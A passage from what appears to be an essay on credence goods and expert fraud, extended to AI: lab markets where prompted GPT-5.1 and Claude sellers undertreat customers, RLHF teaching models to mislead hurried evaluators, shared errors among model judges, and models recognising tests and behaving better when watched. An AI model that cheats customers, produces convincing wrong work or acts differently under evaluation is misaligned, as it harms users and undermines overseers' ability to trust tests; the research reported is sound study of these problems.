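Erlei and Meub conclude that the AI markets were generally more efficient than the human ones, but their efficiency scores are not comparable. The students who played experts received 1.6 when they did not trade, while the AI experts received nothing. A market without any trade therefore produced 12.8 per round with students and 6.4 with models, and both count as 0% efficiency. With neither rule and anonymous experts, GPT-5.1 without an objective scores 47% and the students 13%, although the two markets produced almost the same total income. (The student totals include up to about 1.7 for experts without customers.)

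Concern for others also caused problems. Experts told to care about fairness overtreated at least a quarter of the customers with minor problems, perhaps because this brought the two payoffs closer together. Those told to maximise the total payoff charged so little that they lost about 1 per round without verifiability, so no business could run such a seller for long.

Reputation had no consistent effect. Without verifiability, customers of selfish experts earned 55 per group over the 16 rounds when they could identify the experts and 160 when they could not. Staying out of the market would have earned them 102. With experts that had no stated objective, customers instead earned more when they could identify the experts (184) than when they could not (103).

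AI customers also concentrated on the cheapest expert. Experts with any customers had between 2.5 and 4 on average, compared with about 1.6 in the student markets. In a real market, one dishonest but cheap AI seller could therefore reach most buyers.

### From prompted objectives to trained behaviour

These experiments show that one sentence in the instructions can determine whether a model cheats. With the same information and opportunities, GPT-5.1 undertreated nearly every customer when told to maximise its own payoff and almost none when told to care about fairness. An informational advantage therefore does not by itself make a model dishonest, and a company that uses an AI seller has some control over how the seller treats customers.

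Conclusions about what training has taught a model are harder to draw. The markets without a stated objective offer the best evidence, because the model was not instructed to seek profit. But their instructions were not neutral. The model was told to pretend to be a participant, find a strategy and stay in character. In the markets without liability, it was also told that it had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem. A model that cheats "Player B" in a game with stated payoffs may be playing the game as it understands it, and might treat a real patient or client better. It could also treat them worse, if its training rewarded a kind of cheating that the game does not include.

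A trained tendency also differs from a prompted objective in ways that affect the remedies. A seller can read an objective in a prompt, replace it or show it to customers. A trained tendency may not be written down anywhere, and the developer may not know it exists. If graders preferred long reports, a model may pad its reports even when its prompt contains an instruction to serve the user, in which case disclosing that instruction would mislead the customer.

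The number of markets can also overstate the evidence. Fifty runs of GPT-5.1 show how consistently that model behaves, but not how other models would behave. The two models already differed when neither rule applied: experts told to maximise the total payoff attracted no AI customers when both sides were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and almost all of them when both were GPT-5.1.

Erlei chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly because the other models he tried, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, had trouble following the game. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer generations of models, which may well be better at setting prices and reading markups. Better reasoning would help AI customers avoid bad offers, but it would not make a selfish expert honest. Cheating is the most profitable strategy in a single round when there is neither liability nor verifiability.

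## Experiments on judging AI work

Customers in the laboratory markets found out after every round whether their treatment had worked, but people who take advice from an algorithm often don't find out whether the advice worked. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) tested whether people can tell how good the advice is without this feedback.

### Guessing dots with a biased algorithm

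The three economists paid 1,263 people online to estimate the number of dots in 16 images. Each image had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed. In every round, participants made a guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their guess. They earned more the closer both guesses came to the true number.

The algorithm counted the dots in three small patches and scaled up the result. But it took all three patches from the edges of the image, where there were fewer dots, so its estimates were always too low. The first image had roughly 1,600 dots. The algorithm's estimate was about 600, and a typical participant's first guess was about 400.

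Participants who saw only the estimates never learned to correct for the bias. In all 16 rounds, their revised guesses were on average closer to the algorithm's estimate than their first guesses. Even people whose first guess lay between the estimate and the truth moved toward the estimate, which made their guess worse. Biermann and colleagues concluded that the participants treated the advice as a credence good.

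Following the algorithm was still reasonable, however. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), the revised version of the paper, reports that the biased estimate was closer to the truth than these participants' own first guesses in 14 of the 16 rounds. The people who did worse by following it were those with better judgement than the algorithm, and they had no way of knowing that their judgement was better.

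Other groups of participants received an explanation of how the algorithm worked, the right answer after each round, or both:

| Help given | Reliance on the algorithm | Accuracy of the revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Lower | Worse in the 2022 analysis, "not better" in the 2025 one |
| Right answer after each round | Lower | Better |
| Both | Lowest | About the same as with no help |

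The explanation showed participants the patches on the image, and many participants evidently noticed the problem. But people who know that an estimate is too low still do not know how much to add, and those who abandoned the algorithm fell back on guesses that were usually worse. The size of the harm is uncertain because some participants, especially in the groups with an explanation, entered zero or another number below 100. Without those entries, the harm is smaller and only just statistically significant, so the 2025 version claims only that explanations did not help.

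Showing participants the right answer lets them check the advice afterwards without any effort, which turns its accuracy from a credence attribute into an experience attribute. Participants then did better, though apparently not because they understood the algorithm better. Biermann and colleagues think participants used the last answer as a reference point. Somebody who has just learned that an image had 1,500 dots, and now sees about twice as many, can guess 3,000 without any algorithm. The experiment had no group that got the answers without the advice, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

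A further 302 people, who received both kinds of help, provided better evidence of learning. They followed the algorithm more closely on the half of their images that had evenly spread dots, for which it was accurate. So people can judge advice sensibly when they know why it fails and see the results. But showing them the results requires somebody to know the right answers, and for much AI work nobody does when the user has to decide.

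### Training against hurried evaluators

If evaluators cannot recognise errors, training on their judgements may teach a model to make errors that are harder to recognise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, demonstrated this with two language models that were small even then. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method of training on raters' preferences.)

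One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model of human ratings, either ratings of this kind of task or general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Using two easy tests imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

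Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged AI outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Answers, task-specific ratings | Answers, general ratings | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
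| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 43% → 59% | 41% → 48% | 31% → 46% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41% → 65% | 47% → 70% | 30% → 48% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. In the first column, evaluators did worse than a coin toss.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the untrained model's) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not being careless. But the trained model's programs were more tangled, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, yet evaluators rejected it because its mistake was easy to find. The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing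 evidence and to stop contradicting itself.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than training itself. Looking right after three minutes is a search attribute, while actual correctness was largely a credence attribute for these evaluators, and training improved whichever of the two the reward measured.

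The experiment does not show how large the effect is in current models, or for evaluators with more time. Newer work shows that training need not make outputs harder to judge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared the verdicts of several model judges with those of human annotators on 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after. Most judges agreed with the humans more often on the later answers, and one, the open model Qwen2.5-72B, reached 95% agreement. No judge accepted an answer that the humans had rejected. But the grading method came from SimpleQA, where the grader compares each answer with a stored correct one, so correctness was a search attribute for these judges, which it never was for Wen and colleagues' readers.

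Without a stored answer, people still judge by appearances. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators reported being overwhelmed by the task and relied heavily on an answer's length, its formality and the number of works it cited. A model can easily supply all three, whether or not the content is true.

### Twenty minutes of research

More time and access to outside sources ought to help people judge AI answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers both. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read an answer from GPT-4 and updated their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that the model was right most of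 the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its own answer. Those with suggestions got 73% of their final answers right and those without got 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both groups could have scored 75% by always agreeing with the model, which would have saved each of them about 16 hours of research.

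The research had some value, because people moved less strongly toward the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But on the 12 questions the model got wrong, participants were still more confident in the wrong answer after their research than before. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. That is reasonable if a thorough search would have exposed the error, but these participants often didn't know what to search for. Specialists thought that only 39% of the suggestions for those 12 questions were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

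An earlier experiment seemed more encouraging. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on general-knowledge questions, people were right more often when they exchanged fewer messages with the model, and most often when they exchanged none. This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew on their own and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

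This strategy can produce a good score even if the person evaluates none of the arguments. Suppose a person knows the answer to one question in five, and a model is right 75% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. Together they score 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model also answers correctly every question the person knows. In the other task, questions about long stories that nobody had time to read in full, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. The strategy would not have helped there, so it cannot explain all of the 2022 result.

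These null results concern laypeople, two-choice questions, an early version of GPT-4 and a very simple aid, so they do not show that oversight methods fail in general. They still provide a standard for any such method, which should do better than an evaluator who simply accepts the model's answers.

### Pitches that hide expertise

Evaluators sometimes use a text to judge its writer. A good cover letter is evidence of skill because people without skill find it harder to write one, and AI help could weaken that evidence. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) measured this effect in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators.

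Each job candidate had worked in either data science or management consulting, and each entrepreneur in either retail or education. They wrote a pitch for each of the two fields as if they had experience in it, then revised both pitches with ChatGPT. Evaluators with hiring or investing experience in the field each read eight pitches, knowing which ones had involved ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that each pitch's writer had real experience.

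| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the pitch (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| Variance of the ratings | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Average estimated chance that the writer was experienced | 45% | 45% |
| Average squared error of that estimate | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| What evaluators would pay for further evidence | $37.27 | $39.37 |

ChatGPT made the pitches better and more alike. The evaluators found it harder to tell which writers were experts, though they did not judge more of them to be experts than before. They were also willing to pay about 6% more for a background check or market research.

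The paper reports a loss of accuracy of 4% to 9%, but the size depends on the measure. The 9% comes from the logarithm of the squared error, which gives extra weight to changes in very small errors. The plain squared error rose by only about 1%, which was not statistically significant.

Accuracy was poor even without ChatGPT. Half of the pitches came from experienced writers, so an evaluator who answered "50%" every time would have had a squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' 0.30. Their estimates contained some information but were far too confident. A writer's expertise was thus close to a credence attribute for someone who saw only a short pitch, and ChatGPT made the pitch slightly less informative about it.

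AI help can also make expertise easier to see if experts gain more from it than others do. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* found this pattern among writers from countries where English is not a main language, and some evidence that evaluators judged those writers more accurately when the writers used ChatGPT. The experts may have gained more because they knew the English terms of their field and could direct the chatbot better. Among writers from English-speaking countries, experts gained less than others.

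All of this assumes that evaluators know which pitches involved AI. Most employers don't, and they might keep trusting polished writing that no longer means much.

### Debate and critique

Evaluators who can't check an answer themselves can ask another model, much as a driver can ask a second garage. In debate, two copies of a model argue against each other, in the hope that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws.

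Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so judges could check at least that part of each argument.

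Other studies found that judges were more accurate with debate than with advice from a single model, known as consultancy. But these studies made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right only 50% of the time. A real assistant normally argues for the answer it thinks is correct. If it is right 75% of the time, a debate is worth holding only if judges are then right more than 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had met this standard with a leading model as the adviser.

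In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, which got 75% right on its own. People who could only chat with the model scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had copied its answers. Those who also read one argument for each side scored 73%, about the same as the model alone. This is a weak form of debate because neither side can reply to the other.

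A critique model can turn a credence attribute into a search attribute, because a programmer who would miss a bug in 900 lines of code can often confirm it once someone points to the line. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes such a model, trained at OpenAI. For code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

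Errors are harder to catch when training has shaped them to escape notice. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most studies of AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that finds bugs a hurried reader would miss is useful, but a model trained against the reader and critic together could learn to write bugs that neither catches.

### Model judges and panels

Developers also use a model as the judge. They usually test it by checking how often it agrees with people, but people do not always agree with each other. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two researchers compared 200 pairs of answers and picked the same winner 78% of the time. Each agreed with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, about 75% of the time. By this measure, the model was nearly as good a judge as a second person, but the researchers disagreed too often for the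 measure to show much more.

Model judges also agree with one another. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's choices between pairs of answers with those of models from Google and Anthropic. The agreement scores were 0.77 and 0.71, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two researchers in the reward-shaping study agreed less, at 0.53, but they were judging different material.

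High agreement between judges is reassuring only if they would have disagreed about a bad answer. The same paper reports on cases in which GPT-4.1 had ranked a deliberately biased answer first out of four and an unbiased one last. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with it in 99.8% of these cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 99.4%. This agreement doesn't show whether the biased answers were better in other ways or the three judges shared a weakness. A developer who added either model as a second judge to catch a preference for biased answers would have caught it in almost none of these cases.

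A stronger model is not always a more discerning judge. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested AI judges on 120 labelled records of AI agents from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests under a company's rules. Giving the judges the rules made no difference to the weaker model. The stronger one became stricter but no better at telling good work from bad. A judge that rejects more of everything catches more bad work, so a developer who counted only the failures it caught would mistake the added strictness for an improvement.

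A panel combines several models' verdicts on the same work, for example by majority vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different developers outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost, and was less biased toward the judges' own model families. The benefit depends on the members making different errors.

### How far models share errors

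*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

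In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. They also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Better language models may therefore give less independent opinions, whereas drivers usually expect the best garages to give the most independent ones.

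Shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion twice over, as a simple example shows. Suppose each of two models gets 20% of four-option questions wrong, and a developer investigates whenever their answers differ. Consider 100 questions that the first model got wrong:

| | Second model is also wrong | Gives the same wrong answer | Errors that the comparison exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20 | 7 | 93 |
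| Shared errors | 50 | 30 | 70 |

The second row uses Kim and colleagues' 60% and assumes the second model misses half the questions the first one missed. More than four times as many errors then go unnoticed. The comparison still exposes most errors, so a second model is worth consulting when it costs little. But a third model that tends to make the same errors would add little, as with the correlated reviewers discussed earlier.

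Goel and colleagues found that model judges also favour other models whose mistakes resemble their own. A developer who compares two systems with a single judge may therefore pick the one more similar to the judge. Before choosing a judge or a second reviewer, the developer can test the candidates on questions with known answers and compare which questions each gets wrong. The developer has to assume that the overlap in their mistakes is about the same for work that nobody can check.

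## Field studies with undercover and well-informed customers

A driver who pays for a new part rarely learns whether the old one was worn out. To measure fraud in real markets, economists have chosen or created a problem, sent a customer to an expert with it, and compared what the expert did with what they knew the problem required. Others have checked whether experts treat customers differently when those customers know the trade.

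### Known faults and unsuspecting experts

The economist Henry Schneider loosened the battery cable of his used Subaru, drained some of the coolant and took the car to 40 garages. He told each one that the car sometimes failed to start and asked for a thorough inspection. Only 27 mentioned the loose cable and only 11 the low coolant, according to Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012). Balafoutas and Kerschbamer add that more than half of the repairs in Schneider's study were unnecessary. Garages did not treat him significantly better when he appeared to be a possible repeat customer.

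A garage gains nothing by overlooking low coolant, so some of these failures were probably due to carelessness or lack of skill, which Schneider could not separate from fraud. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013) by studying taxis in Athens, since a long detour is seldom an honest mistake.

Three passengers, each carrying a hidden GPS logger, took taxis from the same stand to the same destination, a minute or two apart. One named only the destination, another said in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English. Greece has a single national taxi tariff, so drivers could expect a Greek stranger to know the fare rules but not the route, and a foreigner to know neither.

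The drivers cheated each passenger mainly in ways that passenger seemed unable to check. Balafoutas (2013), in *Don't get taken for a ride*, reports that both passengers who admitted not knowing the city got detours about twice as long as the local's, but only the foreigner faced many false bills. Over 348 rides, drivers overcharged 23% of foreigners and 6% of Greek speakers, according to Kerschbamer and Sutter's 2017 survey of field experiments. A false bill added about €3 to the fare, while the detours cost less than €1 on average. The design cannot rule out that drivers were also readier to cheat foreigners simply for being foreign. Even so, more than three quarters of foreigners paid the correct fare for the route, although the driver kept all the profit from cheating and would probably never see the passenger again.

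In an earlier version of the study, covering 174 rides, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) reported that drivers cheated passengers who wore a suit and carried a briefcase more than other passengers. The evidence for this was weak once the study included twice as many rides.

### One patient and 180 dentists

Health care leaves more room for honest disagreement, so Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, had four dentists independently assess their test patient. He was a man in his twenties with a small spot of decay that had not gone beyond the enamel, and all four agreed that it needed no filling under the Swiss guidelines. He then visited 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich, bringing the same x-ray to each. The four dentists examined him again during the study to confirm that his teeth had not changed.

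Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. Allowing for chance, the share of all the canton's dentists who would do so for this patient is probably between 21% and 34%. The 50 dentists recommended one to six fillings each, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and together named at least 13 different teeth.

Gottschalk and colleagues cannot rule out diagnostic error, even in a case this simple. But error alone would not explain why, in visits where the patient did not mention an online diagnosis, dentists recommended fillings 38% of the time when he dressed as a student and 20% when he dressed as a bank employee. The direction of the difference is surprising, since a richer patient can afford more treatment. The dentists may have wanted to keep the bank employee as a customer, or may have thought he was better informed.

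The variety of teeth reflects badly on the dentists, but it makes a second opinion more useful. If all 50 had made the same mistake, they would have named the same tooth, and another dentist would probably have repeated it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients with such an x-ray need a filling, and that dentists always recommend one to those who do. Of the 80 who don't need one, about 22 will be told that they do. More than half of the patients who are told to get a filling therefore don't need it, and a second dentist with the same error rate would clear 72% of those who don't. A second opinion saves about 200 francs on average and costs 93. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that it is worth the fee as long as the patient's initial chance of needing a filling is below 47%.

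The study did not test for undertreatment, because that would have meant sending out a patient who needed treatment and leaving him untreated, which the researchers considered unethical.

### Who pays and how busy the expert is

Dentists with time to spare recommended more fillings. Those who overtreated the patient could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. This supports Dulleck and Kerschbamer's advice to choose an expert with a long queue. Another possible explanation is that careless dentists have short queues because patients avoid them. Neither the number of dentists nearby nor the dentist's price level made a significant difference.

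Rasch and Waibel used the national automobile association's tests of 134 German garages, only 4.5% of which charged for a repair they had not done. Overcharging was more common among garages in financial trouble and less common among those with many competitors nearby.

Experts also charge more when somebody else is paying. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) describes an experiment in which Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter had customers take computers with the same faulty memory module to 61 Austrian repair shops. Half of the customers said they had insurance, and their repairs cost 80% more, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. Most of the fraud was billing for extra working time, though some shops also replaced parts that worked. In a later taxi experiment in Athens, drivers overcharged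 passengers more often when the passengers said their employer would reimburse them.

The worst advice in these studies came from life insurance agents in India, who earn commissions on what they sell. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent them undercover customers, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that as few as 5% of the agents' recommendations were suitable. The agents also tended to go along with customers' mistaken beliefs about which product they needed. AI researchers call this sycophancy when a chatbot does it.

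### Customers who know the trade

If experts exploit customers' ignorance, they should treat ordinary customers worse than they treat fellow experts. In Switzerland, Domenighetti and colleagues (1993) found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that doctors may want less surgery for other reasons, or face different prices.

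Childbirth allows a closer comparison, because a woman who is a doctor and one who is not can have similar pregnancies in the same hospital. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, found that mothers who were doctors were almost 10% less likely than other mothers to have a caesarean, and that their choice of hospital and obstetrician explained only about a quarter of the gap. When obstetricians stood to earn more from caesareans, they performed many more on other mothers but hardly any more on doctors. Mothers who were doctors also had better health outcomes, so the extra operations probably did not benefit the other mothers.

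Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, studied nearly 100,000 home sales near Chicago, including some in which estate agents sold their own homes. The agents' homes sold for 3.7% more than comparable homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price would earn only about $167 of that, which is little reward for more than a week of extra work. The client could see the sale price but couldn't know whether a better offer would have come later. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of knowledge and incentives, because an agent selling her own home has an expert's knowledge and also keeps the whole gain.

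Expert knowledge doesn't always help. *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2021) compared patients who were doctors with other patients in the US military health system. The doctors were, at best, only slightly more likely to receive care that guidelines recommend and to avoid care that guidelines consider of little value.

The two findings about doctors may be compatible. Knowledge protected mothers mainly where obstetricians gained by operating, and many military doctors earn a salary, so they may have had less incentive to overtreat. Patients who are doctors may also share their colleagues' mistaken habits and so accept a useless test as readily as other patients. Similarly, an experienced programmer could approve a flaw in an AI system's code because she would have written it the same way.

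### A little knowledge

Most customers can't become experts, but they can look things up. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested whether this helps. They slightly loosened the memory modules in laptops, which then refused to start and beeped. A website gave two possible causes for the beeps: the memory modules or the main board. The economists contacted shops in five German cities and varied what the customer wrote:

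| What the customer added to the request | Average repair price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38 |
| A correct guess (memory modules) | €45 |
| A price limit of €50 | €47 |
| A wrong guess (main board) | €67 |
| A price limit of €200 | €87 |

(The figure for the wrong guess leaves out one bill of €450. With it, the average is €84.50.)

The correct guess did not lower the price, perhaps because it was too vague. A shop could still claim that a module was broken when it only needed pushing back into place. The wrong guess could have raised the price without any dishonesty by the shop, by sending the technician to the wrong part, but 26 of 30 shops surveyed later said it would probably not lengthen the job. A customer who reads the website can't tell which guess is right. If each is equally likely, a customer who mentions one pays about €56 on average, compared with €38 for a customer who says nothing.

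Mentioning another expert was no more effective. The Swiss patient told half of the dentists that he had sent his x-ray to an online diagnosis service and was waiting for a reply. Those dentists recommended fillings in 27% of visits, compared with 29% for the others. In another German experiment, telling a computer shop about an earlier visit to a competitor neither lowered the price nor made a successful repair more likely. Mentioning a second opinion does not seem to make experts more honest, though getting one can still help a customer who compares the two.

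Simple knowledge can help customers when it is enough to judge whether they need a treatment. Gottschalk and colleagues describe experiments in Chinese hospitals, where patients with flu-like symptoms received antibiotics in 64% of visits, but in 39% when they showed that they knew about the inappropriate use of antibiotics. That knowledge applies to anybody with the same symptoms, whereas the need for a filling depends on the particular tooth. For an AI user, a general rule such as "every reference should exist" is probably more useful than a vague suspicion about what is wrong with a report.

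### Why online ratings helped

Other customers' ratings were a better guide than self-diagnosis. In a second experiment, Kerschbamer and colleagues took the same kind of laptop to 58 shops in Berlin, all of which repaired it. Shops with above-median ratings charged €43 on average, and those below the median charged €60.

This is surprising because reviewers could not know what the repair should have cost. Their ratings depended mostly on whether the staff were friendly and the repair worked, both of which customers learn by experience. Shops that did well on these also tended to bill more honestly.

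That link weakens when sellers try to improve their ratings instead of their service. The review site Yelp separates the reviews it recommends from those its software considers less reliable. Positive recommended reviews were associated with lower prices, while positive reviews that Yelp did not recommend were associated with higher prices, as one would expect if dishonest shops had faked some of the unrecommended reviews. AI training can put similar pressure on ratings, as Wen and colleagues' experiment showed.

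### Planted cases as a test of AI systems

Developers use the undercover method whenever they give a model a problem whose answer they already know. A tester who hides a bug in a program and asks a model to review it can immediately check whether the model found the bug, which an ordinary user could not do. The method can also detect overtreatment. A tester could ask for a program to email a shop's delivery dates, knowing that the shop's software already has a setting for this, and see whether the model mentions the setting or writes an unnecessary program.

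The result applies only to cases like the planted ones. In the Swiss study, 28% of dentists recommended a filling to one man who didn't need it, but that is not the share of all recommended fillings that are unnecessary. That share also depends on how many patients need a filling. At the same error rate, 53% of recommended fillings would be unnecessary if one patient in five needed one, but only 16% if three in five did.

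Testers are also limited to planting faults they think of. Suppose a model finds 90% of simple bugs and 20% of subtle design flaws, and real programs contain equal numbers of each. The model will miss 45% of the faults in real programs, but testers who plant only simple bugs will estimate that it misses 10%.

The expert must also fail to recognise the test. The Athens passengers hid their GPS loggers, and a driver was unlikely to meet the researchers twice because the city had about 14,000 taxis. AI systems are harder to test without detection. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one test and one example of real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People did better,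 at 92%, so many of these tests were poorly disguised.

AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive its users or developers. The rate of covert misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief reduced misbehaviour. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

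Tests can greatly understate misbehaviour when a model recognises them. If a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate will be 2%. If a later version recognises 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although users are no better off. Chen and colleagues' reassuring result about repeated tests does not cover a model that can tell most tests from real work.

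Developers can make planted cases harder to spot by starting from real requests and changing only the detail they want to test, as Schneider did when he loosened one cable on an ordinary car. Before relying on the results, they can mix these cases with unaltered requests and ask the model to identify the planted ones. If it does no better than chance, and has no reason to hide that it can tell them apart, the planted cases are probably realistic enough.

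## Reforms that separated assessment from sale

In much of East Asia, doctors traditionally sold the medicines they prescribed and kept the markup. They therefore profited from the treatments they recommended, like a garage that both diagnoses and repairs cars. Several governments have since tried to separate prescribing from selling. This should be easier for drugs than for surgery, because a pharmacist can fill a prescription without repeating the doctor's examination.

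### Doctors who sell medicines

Iizuka (2007), in *Experts' Agency Problems*, studied how Japanese doctors chose among drugs for high blood pressure. The doctors favoured drugs that earned them a higher markup, but they responded more strongly to the patient's cost. Profit only partly determined their choices. Similarly, some students in the laboratory markets gave the right treatment at their own expense.

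Two experiments in China removed doctors' profit from prescribing to some patients. In one, reported in *Insurance Coverage and Agency Problems in Doctor Prescriptions* (2014), Fangwen Lu sent testers to hospital doctors and varied whether the patient had insurance and whether the patient would buy the drugs at the hospital. Doctors could expect a share of the money only if the patient bought the drugs there. When they could expect a share, their prescriptions for insured patients cost 43% more than those for uninsured patients. When the patient planned to buy the drugs elsewhere, insurance made little difference, so the doctors were not simply giving better medicine to people who could afford it.

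Currie, Lin and Meng (2014) used a similar method in *Addressing Antibiotic Abuse in China*. They found that doctors prescribed antibiotics much less often when the patient said he would fill the prescription at another pharmacy, and concluded that financial incentives were the main cause of the overuse.

A national reform is a harder test because doctors have time to find ways around it. Taiwan began separating prescribing from dispensing in 1997, but clinics could keep selling drugs if they employed a pharmacist on site. *Impact of Separating Drug Prescribing and Dispensing on Provider Behaviour* (Chou et al., 2003) compared clinics covered by the reform with clinics not yet covered. In covered clinics without their own pharmacist, the chance that a visit ended in a prescription fell by 17% to 34%, and drug spending fell by 12% to 36%. Prescribing and drug spending hardly changed in clinics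 that employed a pharmacist. Total health spending per visit did not fall, so the reform changed the care doctors provided more than it changed the total cost to patients and insurers.

South Korea banned most dispensing by doctors in 2000. Park and colleagues (2005), in *Antibiotic Use Following a Korean National Policy to Prohibit Medication Dispensing by Physicians*, compared prescriptions before and after the ban:

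| Illness | Patients given antibiotics before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 80.8% | 72.8% |
| Bacterial | 91.6% | 89.7% |

Antibiotics do nothing against viruses, so the larger fall in prescribing for viral illness suggests that doctors mainly cut unnecessary treatment. But nearly three quarters of patients with a viral illness still got antibiotics, even though doctors no longer earned anything by prescribing them. Habit and patients' expectations probably explain much of this remaining prescribing. Doctors went on strike against the reform, and the government raised their fees to make up for the lost income.

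### Scanners and heart treatment

American doctors who bought their own scanners did the opposite, combining assessment and sale where they had been separate. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study by Baker (2010) of records from 1999 to 2005 from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Doctors who were not radiologists had previously sent patients to hospitals or other specialised facilities for MRI scans. They ordered many more scans after they acquired the equipment and could bill for the scans themselves.

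Baker's records show that scanner ownership and use rose together, but not how many of the extra scans were unnecessary. The increase fits the theory of overtreatment, but a doctor may also buy a scanner because he expects to see more patients who need one, and the convenience of scanning on site may help catch problems in people who would never have made a second appointment.

In *Tradeoffs from Integrating Diagnosis and Treatment in Markets for Health Care* (2007), Afendulis and Kessler compared older patients whose cardiologist could also perform angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery, with patients whose cardiologist could only diagnose. On average, the first group's care cost more and their health afterwards was about the same, but some patients did better when one doctor handled both jobs. A rule separating diagnosis from treatment for all cardiologists would have saved money on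 some patients but left others worse off.

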